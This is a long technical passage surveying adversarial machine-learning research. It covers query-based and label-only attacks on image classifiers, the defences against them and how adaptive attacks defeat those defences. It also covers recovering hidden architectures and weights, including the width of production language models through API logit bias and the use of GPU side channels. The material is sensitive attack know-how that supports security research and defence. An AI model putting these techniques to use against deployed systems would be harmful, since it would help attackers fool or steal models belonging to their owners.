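With ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries, untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet never failed and took 73 queries on average, with a median of 11. The median for VGG-16 was 1, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half the images. These are the easiest conditions for an attacker, because any wrong class counts and the limit is fairly large.

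The attack relies on a general idea of how image classifiers work. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose stripes because convolutional networks are especially sensitive to them, and squares because they suit the filters in such networks. But the attack also works on other designs. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) reports that it fooled an undefended vision transformer on 97.90% of images within 1,000 queries, compared with 99.47% for a ResNet-50.

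Square Attack can outperform attacks that use the model's weights. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested an adversarially trained MNIST network with an L2 limit of 2.5. The white-box attack PGD left the network with 36.0% robust accuracy after 100 restarts, because the network's gradients were misleading. Square Attack left it with 2.4% after a single run.

*Superpixel Attack* (2025) still uses random search, but replaces the squares with areas that follow the content of the image. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) say in *Random Logit Scaling* that a strong score-based attack now needs only dozens of queries, compared with thousands for a label-only attack.

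### Walking along the boundary

A label gives an attacker much less information, because it changes only when the image crosses a boundary between classes. Label-only attacks therefore start with an image on the other side of the boundary and move it towards the original.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack. An untargeted attack starts from random noise that the model misclassifies, and a targeted one starts from a real image of the target class. Each step moves the image slightly in a random direction that keeps its distance from the original image the same, then moves it slightly closer to the original. The attack keeps the result only if the model's answer is still wrong. If too many of the random moves fail, the attack makes them smaller.

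The Boundary Attack's distortions were close to those of the Carlini-Wagner attack. In untargeted tests, its median L2 distortion was about 0.13 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.15 for Carlini-Wagner, and about 1.7 on MNIST, compared with 1.3. But the Boundary Attack used about 1.2 million queries per image on a ResNet-50, while the Carlini-Wagner attack used 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes.

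Hiding the gradients can't stop this attack, since it never uses them. It worked on defensively distilled networks, with a distortion of about 0.20 on CIFAR-10. Brendel and colleagues also used it to fool two of Clarifai's commercial models, which recognised brands and celebrities. Those models were harder to attack than VGG-19, and some of the altered images had slightly noticeable noise.

HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, developed, gets more out of each query. The Boundary Attack throws away every failed move, but a failed move shows which way the boundary lies. HopSkipJump repeats three steps:

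1. Use binary search between the original image and the current adversarial example to find a point almost exactly on the boundary.
2. Try about 100 or more tiny random moves from that point. Add up the directions that keep the answer wrong, and subtract those that restore the correct one. The total approximates the direction of the gradient.
3. Take a larger step in that direction, halving it until the model's answer is wrong.

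The table gives the median L2 distortion on ResNets after a given number of queries, with the Boundary Attack for comparison.

| Test | HopSkipJump, 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries | Boundary Attack, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 | 2.71 |
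| ImageNet, targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 | 40.92 |

On CIFAR-10, 5,000 to 10,000 queries were enough to match the distortion that Carlini and Wagner reported for white-box targeted attacks, though the networks differed. Targeted attacks on ImageNet remained much harder. Even after 20,000 queries, the median distortion was about 11 times the white-box average of 0.96.

The target's architecture made little difference. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright attacked two networks they had trained on CIFAR-10, a 20-layer ResNet and a more complex 121-layer DenseNet. After 20,000 queries, the median untargeted distortion was 0.13 for the ResNet and 0.12 for the DenseNet.

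Researchers are still trying to reduce the number of queries these attacks need. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) propose more efficient label-only attacks, and *GuidedRay* (2026) focuses on targeted ones.

### What makes these attacks harder

A model's owner can defend against these attacks by limiting queries, returning only labels, looking for suspicious series of queries, or distorting the scores. These measures help only if the weights are private, because an attacker who has the weights doesn't need to query the model. But all four work just as well if the architecture is public.

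**Query limits and prices.** Query limits have to be very strict to stop the best attacks. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright report that Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019. At that rate, 10,000 queries take less than six minutes and 2.7 million take about 25 hours. In 2018, one of Clarifai's services charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500. At that price, the median targeted attack would have cost about $22 if the attacker could see full probabilities and about $6,500 if the attacker could see only labels. An untargeted attack of 73 queries would have been free. An attacker may also be able to avoid a limit by opening several accounts.

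Returning only labels rules out score-based attacks and makes the attacker use far more queries. An attacker using HopSkipJump can still succeed with a few thousand queries, at least in untargeted attacks. Returning only labels also withholds confidence scores from honest customers, some of whom need them.

**Detecting repeated queries.** Query attacks submit many nearly identical images. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of queries and checking it for such a series. The paper also introduced "query blinding", a class of attacks designed to evade this kind of detector. *Blacklight* (2020) criticises the 2019 detector for catching only a small share of an attack's queries, so that a persistent attacker could continue with other accounts.

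The defense Blacklight rejects each query that is too similar to an earlier one. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that it reduced the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%. According to *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Blacklight's developers estimated that if it cleared its history once a day, an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes adaptive attacks that don't have to wait, because they adjust the size and direction of their changes so that no two queries are similar enough to be caught. It also warns of false alarms, since ordinary users sometimes submit similar images. A surrogate attack can submit just one finished image, which leaves no series of queries to detect.

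The model's owner can return misleading probabilities while keeping the predicted class the same. Dashtbani and colleagues multiply the logits by a new random number for each query. If the top two logits are 4.0 and 2.5, multiplying by 0.5 makes the gap between them 0.75, and multiplying by 10 makes it 15. An attacker who sees the gap shrink can't tell whether the latest change to the image or the random number caused it. But the attacker can average out some of the randomness by repeating each query, though the attack then needs more queries.

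Fixed distortions avoid this problem but may have a pattern that an attacker can exploit. A defence called AAA adjusts the scores so that the attacker's loss appears to rise where it is really falling. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, got past AAA by reversing the search direction whenever the search stopped making progress. This lowered the defended model's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%. Dashtbani and colleagues developed much the same attack and called it Pendulum.

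Javeri and colleagues developed Gradient Confusion, a newer fixed distortion. For each query, the defence calculates the model's true gradient and looks for probabilities that are fairly close to the real ones but would lead the attacker in a different direction. For example, it might report 0.65 and 0.35 instead of 0.9 and 0.1.

On CIFAR-10, with at most 1,000 queries per image, the defence cut Square Attack's success rate from 87.76% to 4.15% in L2 and from 99.38% to 30.71% in L-infinity, without changing accuracy on unaltered images. The researchers then adapted Square Attack in two ways and tested it on a vision transformer with 1,000 ImageNet images. Against the defence, the version that averaged ten answers per query succeeded 24.04% of the time, and the other, Pendulum, succeeded 30.12% of the time. The better adaptation reached 36.19% against random scaling and 40.53% against AAA,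 two other defences.

This is a weak adaptive test, because averaging is meant for random defences, which Gradient Confusion is not, and Pendulum was designed for a different defence, AAA. The ordinary L-infinity version of Square Attack had already succeeded 33.83% of the time against Gradient Confusion on the same transformer, so the adaptations may not have made the attack any stronger. An attack designed for Gradient Confusion, or one allowed more than 1,000 queries, might do much better.

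The defence also makes the model take about 15% longer to answer. It distorted the probabilities more on average than any of the four other defences in the comparison, so customers who rely on those probabilities would get less accurate ones.

An attacker can also ignore the scores and use only the predicted class. Fu and colleagues point out that a defence like theirs, which never changes the predicted class, has no effect on such a label-only attack. Gradient Confusion also leaves the predicted class unchanged, so the label-only attack HopSkipJump would work as well against the defended model as against the original.

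## Recovering a hidden architecture

Premise 3 is that a hidden architecture stays hidden. This doesn't matter for attacks that only query the target, but it might for surrogate attacks, because adversarial examples often transfer better between networks of the same family. An attacker who uses a surrogate therefore has a reason to find out how the target is built, and can look for evidence in its outputs or in the hardware that runs it.

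### Guessing the design from the answers

In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, Oh et al. (2017) treated recovering a hidden architecture as an ordinary classification problem, with networks in place of images. They trained 10,000 MNIST networks of varied design and discarded the inaccurate ones. They then gave the same 100 digit images to 5,000 networks and trained a metamodel to predict a network's attributes from its outputs. The 12 attributes included the number of layers, the activation function and training details such as the batch size.

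On new networks, the metamodel was right 73.4% of the time on average, compared with 34.9% for random guessing. It was right 94.9% of the time about whether a network used max pooling, which shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small area. For the number of convolutional layers, which had three possible answers, it was right 67.1% of the time. Optimising the 100 inputs instead of using ordinary digits raised the average to 80.1%.

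These figures are for targets that return probabilities. When the target returned only the top class, accuracy with ordinary digits was 39.5%, barely better than guessing, because accurate networks agree on nearly every digit. A specially made image still revealed whether a network used max pooling 94.8% of the time, because networks with pooling tended to label it 1 and those without tended to label it 0.

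The metamodel also needs example networks that resemble the target. When the targets had more layers than any of the examples, the version with optimised inputs kept about 81% of its advantage over guessing. Oh and colleagues trained their examples on the target's training data, which an attacker can rarely get. *DREAM* (2023) proposes a method that doesn't need that data.

Oh and colleagues used 19 public ImageNet networks from five families. With 100 queries, they identified the right family 90.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They then made untargeted adversarial examples on surrogates from the predicted family.

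| What the attacker knows | Images misclassified |
|---|---|
| Architecture and weights | 100% |
| The true family | 86.2% |
| The predicted family | 85.7% |
| Nothing, so uses one surrogate from each family | 82.2% |

Identifying the family gave the attacker an average gain of only 3.5 percentage points. Knowing the true family added 12 points against ResNets and 10 against DenseNets but subtracted 6 against SqueezeNets. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer can do nearly as well by covering all the likely families.

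### Measuring the design exactly

For networks built from ReLU units, an attacker can sometimes measure the architecture instead of guessing it. The small network used earlier to explain backpropagation shows how:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, −3x₁ + 2x₂)

score = 3h₁ + 4h₂

Suppose the attacker keeps x₂ at 1 and raises x₁ from 0 to 1. The slope of the score is −12 until x₁ reaches 0.5, −6 until x₁ reaches about 0.67, and 6 after that. The slope changes where a hidden unit switches on or off, so the network must have at least two hidden units. The attacker can work out the units' weights by measuring how the slope changes in different directions.

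*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* had used such points in 2020 to recover the weights of deeper networks, but assumed that the attacker knew the number and sizes of the layers. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, removed this assumption for fully connected networks. They work through the network one layer at a time, trying larger and larger guesses for each layer's width. If a guess is too large, the weights they recover for the next layer end in zeros, one for each extra unit. A guess of 23 for a layer of 20 units would produce three zeros.

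Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, did the same for convolutional networks. A convolutional unit sees only a small patch of the image, so its recovered weights are zero everywhere else. The size of the patch gives the size of the layer's grid of weights, and the distance between neighbouring patches gives how far the grid moves at each step. They recovered the exact architecture of every network they tested, even when the network returned only its predicted class.

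These methods recover the weights too, so the attacker gets a white-box copy. Shen and colleagues conclude that hiding the architecture is not a promising way to keep a model confidential. But the methods depend on the sharp corners in ReLU's output, and no one has extended them to a large commercial model.

An attacker can't always determine the architecture from a model's outputs, because different networks can compute the same function. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) widens a layer of a toy model from 32 units to 34 without changing any output, by adding two units that cancel each other. This ambiguity doesn't protect the owner from adversarial examples, because networks that compute the same function have the same gradients with respect to the input, and the attacker can use any of them.

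### The width of a language model

Attackers have recovered much less of commercial language models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) give several reasons why the ReLU methods don't apply to them. Language models take words as input, which an attacker can't change by a tiny amount, and they contain many kinds of component besides ReLUs. They are also far larger, and services return their outputs with limited precision.

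Carlini and colleagues started from the last layer instead. This layer turns the hidden state, a list of h numbers, into a logit for every token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary. The model's width, h, is usually a few thousand, while the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens.

Suppose a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, and turns the hidden state (a, b) into the logits

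(a, b, a + b, 2a − b)

The third logit is the sum of the first two, whatever the prompt. Each answer contains four numbers, but once the attacker has two independent answers, every further answer is a weighted sum of them. In general, the number of independent answers, called the rank, stops growing when it reaches the model's width, h. Rounding errors obscure this limit, so the researchers look for a sharp drop in the singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes. They found the width to within 1 on five of six open models. The exception, GPT-2 Small, has a nominal width of 768 but uses only 757 dimensions, the number the attack found.

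No commercial service returned every logit, but some returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. An attacker could use the bias to push any token into the top five, read its log-probability and then subtract the bias. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers spent $1 to find that its ada model had a width of 1,024 and $2 to find that babbage had a width of 2,048. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the results but asked them not to publish those two widths. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently discovered the same weakness and estimated GPT-3.5's width at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024).

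OpenAI and Google then restricted these features. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what an attacker can still learn if the service reveals only the log-probability of each token it produces. They repeated each prompt until enough of the same tokens had appeared under all the prompts, then estimated the rank. They also measured how long the first token of each reply took to arrive, which gives clues about the number of layers and the total number of weights.

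On 32 open models, the estimates of width were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models. Estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53% for models with at least three billion parameters. For models with billions of parameters, the attack needs more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost more than $200,000 at $1 per million. The restrictions therefore make the attack much less precise and far more expensive.

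A model's owner can also mislead attackers about its architecture. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 by adding random noise in extra dimensions of its last layer.

None of this helps an attacker much with adversarial examples, because a model's width doesn't show which way to change an input. Carlini and colleagues also recovered the last layer's weights for some models, up to a transformation that can't be determined from the outputs, but they saw no obvious way to recover earlier layers.

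### Traces in the hardware

An attacker who can observe the hardware may learn the network's whole architecture. A GPU runs each layer as one or more small programs, called kernels, which read their inputs from memory and write their results back. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on a device that the attacker physically holds. The attack, later named DeepSniffer, uses the timing and addresses of memory traffic but not its contents, so encrypting the data doesn't prevent it.

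Different types of layer leave different patterns of memory access. A ReLU layer writes as much data as it reads, while a pooling layer writes less. If a layer reads from an address that an earlier layer wrote to, the two are connected. The volume of data limits a layer's possible dimensions. For example, a ReLU layer that reads 802,816 values could have 64 channels of 112 by 112 values or 256 channels of 56 by 56. The sizes of neighbouring layers help narrow down the options.

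Hu and colleagues misidentified about 30% of kernels when they considered each one alone, because many kernels look alike. But designers tend to arrange layers in familiar orders, such as a convolution followed by normalisation and ReLU. They therefore borrowed a method from speech recognition that uses the surrounding words to interpret an unclear one. The predicted sequence of layers had an error rate of 2% for VGG-16 and 13% for a large, irregular network called NASNet. Hu and colleagues collected the traces with Nvidia's profiling software rather than a physical probe, so a real attacker might have noisier data.

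Some hardware attacks also recover the weights. *CloakLM* (2026) describes an earlier attack, Hermes, that reconstructs the architecture and weights from the data passing between a computer's main processor and its GPU. *Kraken* (2026) infers weights from a GPU's electromagnetic emissions. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) concludes that deep-learning models remain vulnerable to a broad range of such attacks.

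### What the architecture was worth

Hu and colleagues then measured how much the recovered architecture helped an attacker. They ran targeted attacks against ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet images from each of ten classes. Each attack made its adversarial examples on four surrogate models at once, using the method Liu, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2016, and the attacks differed only in their choice of surrogates.

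| Surrogates | Success rate |
|---|---|
| SqueezeNet, Inception, AlexNet and DenseNet | 14.6% |
| Four VGG networks | 18.1% |
| Four DenseNets | 25.5% |
| Four deeper ResNets (34 to 152 layers) | 43% |
| Networks with the recovered architecture | 75.9% |

*NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) summarises the gain from recovering the architecture as almost threefold. That figure is relative to attacks using DenseNets, the best surrogates from another family. An attacker who already knew that the target was a ResNet would gain a factor of about 1.8.

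This is the best evidence that hiding an architecture has some value. The effect is much larger than in Oh and colleagues' test, probably because these attacks were targeted. The attacker didn't need a perfect reconstruction. The recovered design lacked one normalisation layer, had an extra ReLU, and left some layer sizes uncertain.

The test covers only one target network, though, and an attacker with enough queries doesn't need to know the architecture. The targeted query attack on Inception v3 almost always succeeded without this knowledge, but it typically took more than 10,000 queries. Secrecy therefore matters most against an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer and can submit only a few inputs.

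### Disguising a network

Oblivious RAM can hide memory traffic by disguising the addresses that a program uses. Hu and colleagues consider it impractical for GPUs because it can increase memory traffic tenfold.

Li and colleagues' tool, NeurObfuscator, changes the network instead. It splits layers, widens them or inserts layers that have no effect, such as one that adds zero to its input. The network computes the same function but leaves a different trace. When the tool disguised ResNet-18, the layer sequence an attacker recovered was 44 edits away from the real one, and the network took only 2% longer to run. In another test, a layer with 64 input and 128 output channels appeared to have 207 and 93. These results are for predictors like DeepSniffer's. An attacker who knows about the tool could try training a predictor on disguised networks.

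Models inside mobile apps need to be hidden differently, because anyone can unpack the app and read the model file. *ModelObfuscator* gives layers meaningless names, moves their weights from the model file into the software that runs it, and adds false connections and extra layers. On ten models, this had a negligible effect on speed and took 20% more storage. But the app must still contain everything needed to run the model, so a determined attacker can study the software as well as the file.

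A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor that even the device's owner is not supposed to be able to read, so it can keep part of the calculation out of an attacker's reach. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) gives the GPU scrambled weights and keeps the information needed to unscramble the results in the trusted area. The GPU still does most of the computation, and throughput is about 71% of what the same hardware achieves without the scrambling.

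Zheng and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the architecture and the scrambling method. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle by relying on secret numbers rather than a secret design. They also assume that the trusted hardware is perfectly secure, and leave leaks through timing and power use to future work.

Their tests measure how accurate a copy an attacker can make. Attacks that used the scrambled weights produced copies only 56% as accurate as those made from queries alone. An attacker would do better to ignore the scrambled weights and use queries, so the defence can at best turn a white-box attack into a black-box one.

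The disguises have the same limit. They preserve the network's function, so the same adversarial examples still fool it and query attacks still work. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, surveyed more than 100 papers on model theft and defences against it. They found that attackers can fool many of the defences and that others work only under specific conditions.

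### Models built on public ones

Developers often start from a public model and train it further for a particular task, which leaves an attacker little to recover. *ModelObfuscator* describes an attack that compares a model taken from an app with public models on the web, finds one with similar structure and weights, and uses it as the surrogate. Zheng and colleagues also assume that the attacker has the public model from which the developer made the protected one.

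Such an attacker knows the architecture and also has a good approximation to the target's weights, since further training often changes the public model's weights only slightly. The public model is therefore a better surrogate than a network with the same architecture trained from scratch. Image jailbreaks also transferred mainly between models this closely related.

A developer in this position would therefore need to hide which public model they started from, which may be difficult. Finlayson and colleagues report that one complete output, with a value for every token in the vocabulary, is enough to identify the language model that produced it.

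## Secret components and different copies for different users

An owner who hides a model relies on one fixed secret. The owner can instead make models differ on purpose, by adding a randomly chosen component or giving each customer a different version. The random choice then works somewhat like a cryptographic key. The design can be public, and if one version leaks, the owner can replace it with a new random one. If replacing it is easy, the random choice meets one of Carlini and colleagues' conditions for a legitimate secret.

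A wrong key to a good cipher is useless even if it is nearly right, but the wrong model may still help an attacker. Two models for the same task have a lot in common, however randomly their owner chose them, so an adversarial example made on one may transfer to the other. The protection depends on how often this transfer happens, and a test can measure that only if the attacker tries to make examples that transfer.

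### MagNet's randomly chosen autoencoders

MagNet, a defence that Meng and Chen published in 2017, puts autoencoders in front of an unchanged classifier. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. One trained on ordinary images copies them well and unusual images badly. MagNet uses some autoencoders as detectors, which reject an image if the copy differs too much from it. Another, the reformer, passes its copy to the classifier in place of the image, because copying tends to remove small adversarial changes.

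When an attacker ran the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack on the classifier alone, MagNet rejected or correctly classified 99.5% of the adversarial examples on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10. But when the attacker also had the reformer's weights, every example fooled it. Meng and Chen thought a white-box attacker would be very difficult to stop, so they proposed a defence against a grey-box attacker, who knows the classifier and everything about the autoencoders except their weights.

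They trained eight autoencoders of the same architecture on CIFAR-10, using the loss

Σᵢ MSE(x, aeᵢ(x)) − α · Σᵢ MSE(aeᵢ(x), average of all eight copies)

where MSE is the mean squared difference between two images. The first term rewards accurate copies, and the second rewards autoencoders for differing from the average. MagNet then picked one of the eight at random as its reformer.

Accuracy was about 0% when the attacker had used the same autoencoder as MagNet. When the attacker had used a different one, it was 90% to 94%, about the same as on unaltered images. When both chose at random, it was about 81%. This is the expected average, since the attacker guesses wrong seven times out of eight, and 7/8 of 92.5% is 81%.

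But the test made transfer unlikely. The attack used one autoencoder at a time with κ = 0, so each example only just fooled that autoencoder. Meng and Chen had removed the detectors because the published attack could handle only one network, and they thought it would be unfair to use high-confidence examples without detectors to reject them. They recognised that an attacker might try to fool all the autoencoders at once, but they expected this to get harder as the number of autoencoders grew and did not test it.

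### Attacking a copy of the defence

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, ran the missing test. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, all different from the 16 that the defender would use, and looked for an image that got past all 32. Their attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ_c(x′) + d · ℓ_d(x′)

ℓ_c(x′) = Σⱼ max( max{Z(Rⱼ(x′))ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(Rⱼ(x′))ₜ, −κ )

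ℓ_d(x′) = Σⱼ max( Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0 )

Rⱼ is a reformer, Dⱼ is a detector's score, and τⱼ is the threshold above which the detector rejects an image. The term ℓ_c sums the usual gap between logits over all the reformers, and ℓ_d penalises any detector score above its threshold. A binary search sets c and d together.

Suppose there are three reformers, and the target class leads by 0.4 on the first but trails by 1.2 on the second and 0.9 on the third. An attack on the first reformer alone with κ = 0 would already have stopped. With κ = 1, the joint loss is −0.4 + 1.2 + 0.9 = 1.7, and it keeps falling until it reaches its minimum of −3, when the target leads by at least 1 on all three. An image that is classified as the target through many different autoencoders is likely to be classified the same way through another one that the attack did not use.

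Carlini and Wagner used κ = 1 and set their own detectors to reject 1% of ordinary images, compared with 0.1% for the defender's. The stricter setting left a margin for differences between the two sets of detectors. The attack made MagNet classify images as a randomly chosen target class 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average L2 distortion was 2.25 on MNIST, compared with 1.64 for an undefended network, and 0.45 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.30. MagNet therefore increased the distortion by 37% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10, though Carlini and Wagner had not tuned their settings to reduce it. They built the CIFAR-10 version of MagNet from the paper's description because the published code did not include it.

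This adaptive attack stayed within the limits that Meng and Chen had set, since it never used the defender's autoencoders. Carlini and Wagner advise anyone who claims grey-box robustness to test it the same way, using a copy of the defence as the surrogate. An attacker who lacks the weights can be more effective with this method than by transferring examples from an undefended model.

The attacker did know the design of the autoencoders. Meng and Chen suggested varying the autoencoders' architectures as well, but neither paper tested this. An attacker could respond by training autoencoders of several designs and adding them to the sum.

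### Secret keys for image transformations

The block-wise defence, which scrambles each image with a secret key before classifying it, raises the same problem. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* does test it against adaptive attackers who guess the key, average gradients over 30 keys, or train a surrogate with a key of their own. The paper also argues that finding a key close to the real one is difficult.

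But an attacker may not need to find the key. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022) introduces both a defence with a private key and an attack, Parametric Bypass Approximation, that works without the key. The attacker fits a new function to stand in for the secret transformation, then attacks the classifier with this function in front of it. BPDA, the earlier method for bypassing such transformations, runs the real defence on the forward pass. An attacker without the key can't do that, so the new attack uses the stand-in on both the forward and backward passes. The attack broke an existing key-based defence and found more adversarial examples for the paper's own defence than other attacks did.

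A year later, *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) reported that carefully designed adaptive attacks can bypass the previous key-based defence, and proposed a new one. A secret key that is impossible to guess can still protect very little if the classifier responds to much the same features whichever key is used.

### One buyer against another

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, use self-driving cars to illustrate how one buyer could attack another. A malicious buyer tests altered road signs on their own car until one fools it, then puts that sign where it will fool passing cars that run the same model.

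Query attacks are much harder against a stranger's car, because the attacker would need to show it perhaps 10,000 images. The attacker has only one or a few attempts, so the attack has to transfer from another model. Giving users different copies has the best chance of helping in this situation.

The simplest way to make copies differ is to retrain the model with new random numbers. Researchers have tried to improve on this by training a set of models together so that they share few adversarial examples, or by modifying one trained model for each buyer with little computation.

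### Adversarially-disjoint models

Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *What's in the box?!*, trained sets of three to eight models to have as few adversarial examples in common as possible. They call these models adversarially disjoint. Each customer gets one at random. The attacker has the weights of at least one model but not the training data, and may be

- static, unaware that other versions exist;
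- skilled, with one model and attacks chosen to transfer well;
- an oracle, with several models to attack at once.

The training loss combines ordinary classification with two kinds of penalty. One penalises pairs of models whose gradients point in similar directions. The other applies when a step along model j's gradient increases model i's loss:

max( Lᵢ(x + ε · ∇ₓLⱼ, y) − Lᵢ(x, y), 0 )

A second version of this term uses a smooth approximation to the gradient's sign, to cover L-infinity attacks.

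Separating the models' gradients was not enough to stop adversarial examples from transferring. When Abdelnabi and Fritz used only the penalty on similar gradient directions, the other models' accuracy on transferred examples was 21%. It was 85.9% with only the penalties on transfer and 96.2% with both kinds of penalty. They explain that a loss is not linear, so two perpendicular directions can both increase it.

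The next table gives the average accuracy of the other models in the set on adversarial CIFAR-10 examples made with PGD against one member. PGD could change each pixel value by about 8 levels out of 255. The comparison is with three models trained separately, each with adversarial training.

| Attack | Adversarially trained | 3 disjoint models | 8 disjoint models |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 59.0% | 95.8% | 89.9% |
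| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 74.1% | 93.6% | 93.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 40 | 8.3% | 89.5% | 79.1% |

The disjoint models also kept their accuracy on unaltered images, at about 94%, compared with 85% for the adversarially trained ones. But an attacker who happens to hold the same version as the victim can reduce that version's accuracy to about zero, so the average accuracy under PGD over a set of eight is 7/8 of 89.9%, or 78.7%. Adversarial training partly protects against that attacker too.

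With three models, accuracy was higher under PGD (95.8%) than on unaltered images (94.1%). Each model had probably learned to use changes made along another's gradient as a clue to the right answer, which would help only against attacks like those in training. High-confidence Carlini-Wagner examples did transfer more often, and with eight models the results varied widely between pairs.

The oracle's results look surprisingly good for the defence. An attacker with three of the four models reduced their accuracy to about 0%, but the fourth still classified 96.9% of the images correctly in one test and 98.4% in another. The attacker needed all four models to fool the whole set. However, the attacker used PGD, which resembles the attack the models had learned to resist. Abdelnabi and Fritz did not combine several models with the high-confidence attack. None of their attackers trained a set of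 disjoint models either, although Carlini and Wagner's success against MagNet suggests this is worth trying.

All the models were ResNet-18s, so only their weights differed. The experiments also didn't compare these models with ordinary retrained ones, so they don't show how much the special training added.

These models work poorly as secret keys because new ones are hard to generate. Adding a fifth model to a finished set of four gave worse results than training all five together. Eight versions are also very few for a mass-market product, since one buyer in eight would have the same version as the attacker.

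### Rewriting a model for each buyer

Zhang, Xu and colleagues produce copies much more cheaply. They train one classifier M and combine its output with that of a small component R, which a secret seed determines for each buyer:

copy(x) = M(x) + R(x), rescaled so that the scores add up to 1

In the attractor-based method, R compares the image with secret random patterns and adds the results to the class scores. This creates steep bumps and holes in the scores, in different places for each copy, and an attack that follows the slope tends to end up in one of them. A simple version, spread spectrum, uses one pattern per class. A more complex version, QIM, uses several and makes the scores rise and fall repeatedly, so almost every image has a bump or hole nearby.

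Their permutation-based method needs no patterns. It adds a shuffled copy of the classifier's own scores, multiplied by a constant such as 0.8. Suppose the shuffle in the attacker's copy adds 0.8 times the "cat" score to "dog". If M gives a picture of a cat 0.95 for "cat" and 0.05 for "dog", the final scores are 0.95 for "cat" and 0.05 + 0.76 = 0.81 for "dog". If the attacker alters the picture so that M's scores become 0.80 and 0.20, "dog" gets 0.20 + 0.64 = 0.84 and wins. In another buyer's copy, the shuffle adds 0.8 times the "cat" score to "ship" instead. The altered picture then scores only 0.64 for "ship", so "cat" still wins with 0.80.

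The example also suggests that an attacker can get past the defence by continuing until M itself gives "dog" 0.90 and "cat" 0.10. "Dog" then wins in every copy, because it scores at least 0.90 and no other class can score more than 0.10 + 0.72 = 0.82, which "cat" reaches in a copy that adds the "dog" score to it.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested the methods on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. They ran three label-only attacks on one copy: the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and GeoDA, which uses the geometry of the decision boundary. The table shows how often an adversarial example that fooled that copy also fooled another.

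| How the copies differ | CIFAR-10: Boundary | HopSkipJump | GeoDA | GTSRB: Boundary | HopSkipJump | GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 5.5% | 5.8% | 27.0% | 5.4% | 7.0% | 7.8% |
| Permutation | 22.7% | 34.0% | 20.5% | 7.9% | 19.8% | 12.1% |
| Spread spectrum | 40.1% | 47.7% | 39.1% | 28.4% | 27.5% | 13.5% |
| QIM | 3.7% | 2.5% | 9.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 8.4% |
| Retraining and permutation | 5.4% | 4.5% | 13.1% | 2.3% | 2.7% | 4.6% |
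| Retraining and spread spectrum | 5.2% | 4.5% | 21.5% | 2.7% | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| Retraining and QIM | 3.7% | 2.5% | 5.3% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 2.3% |

Plain retraining did well in five of the six tests, and permutation or spread spectrum alone was usually worse. QIM was better than retraining in five tests and slightly worse in the other. It also requires far fewer resources, needing 2 KB of storage per copy and 0.4 milliseconds per image, compared with about an hour of GPU training for each retrained copy. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 96.3% to 94.5%.

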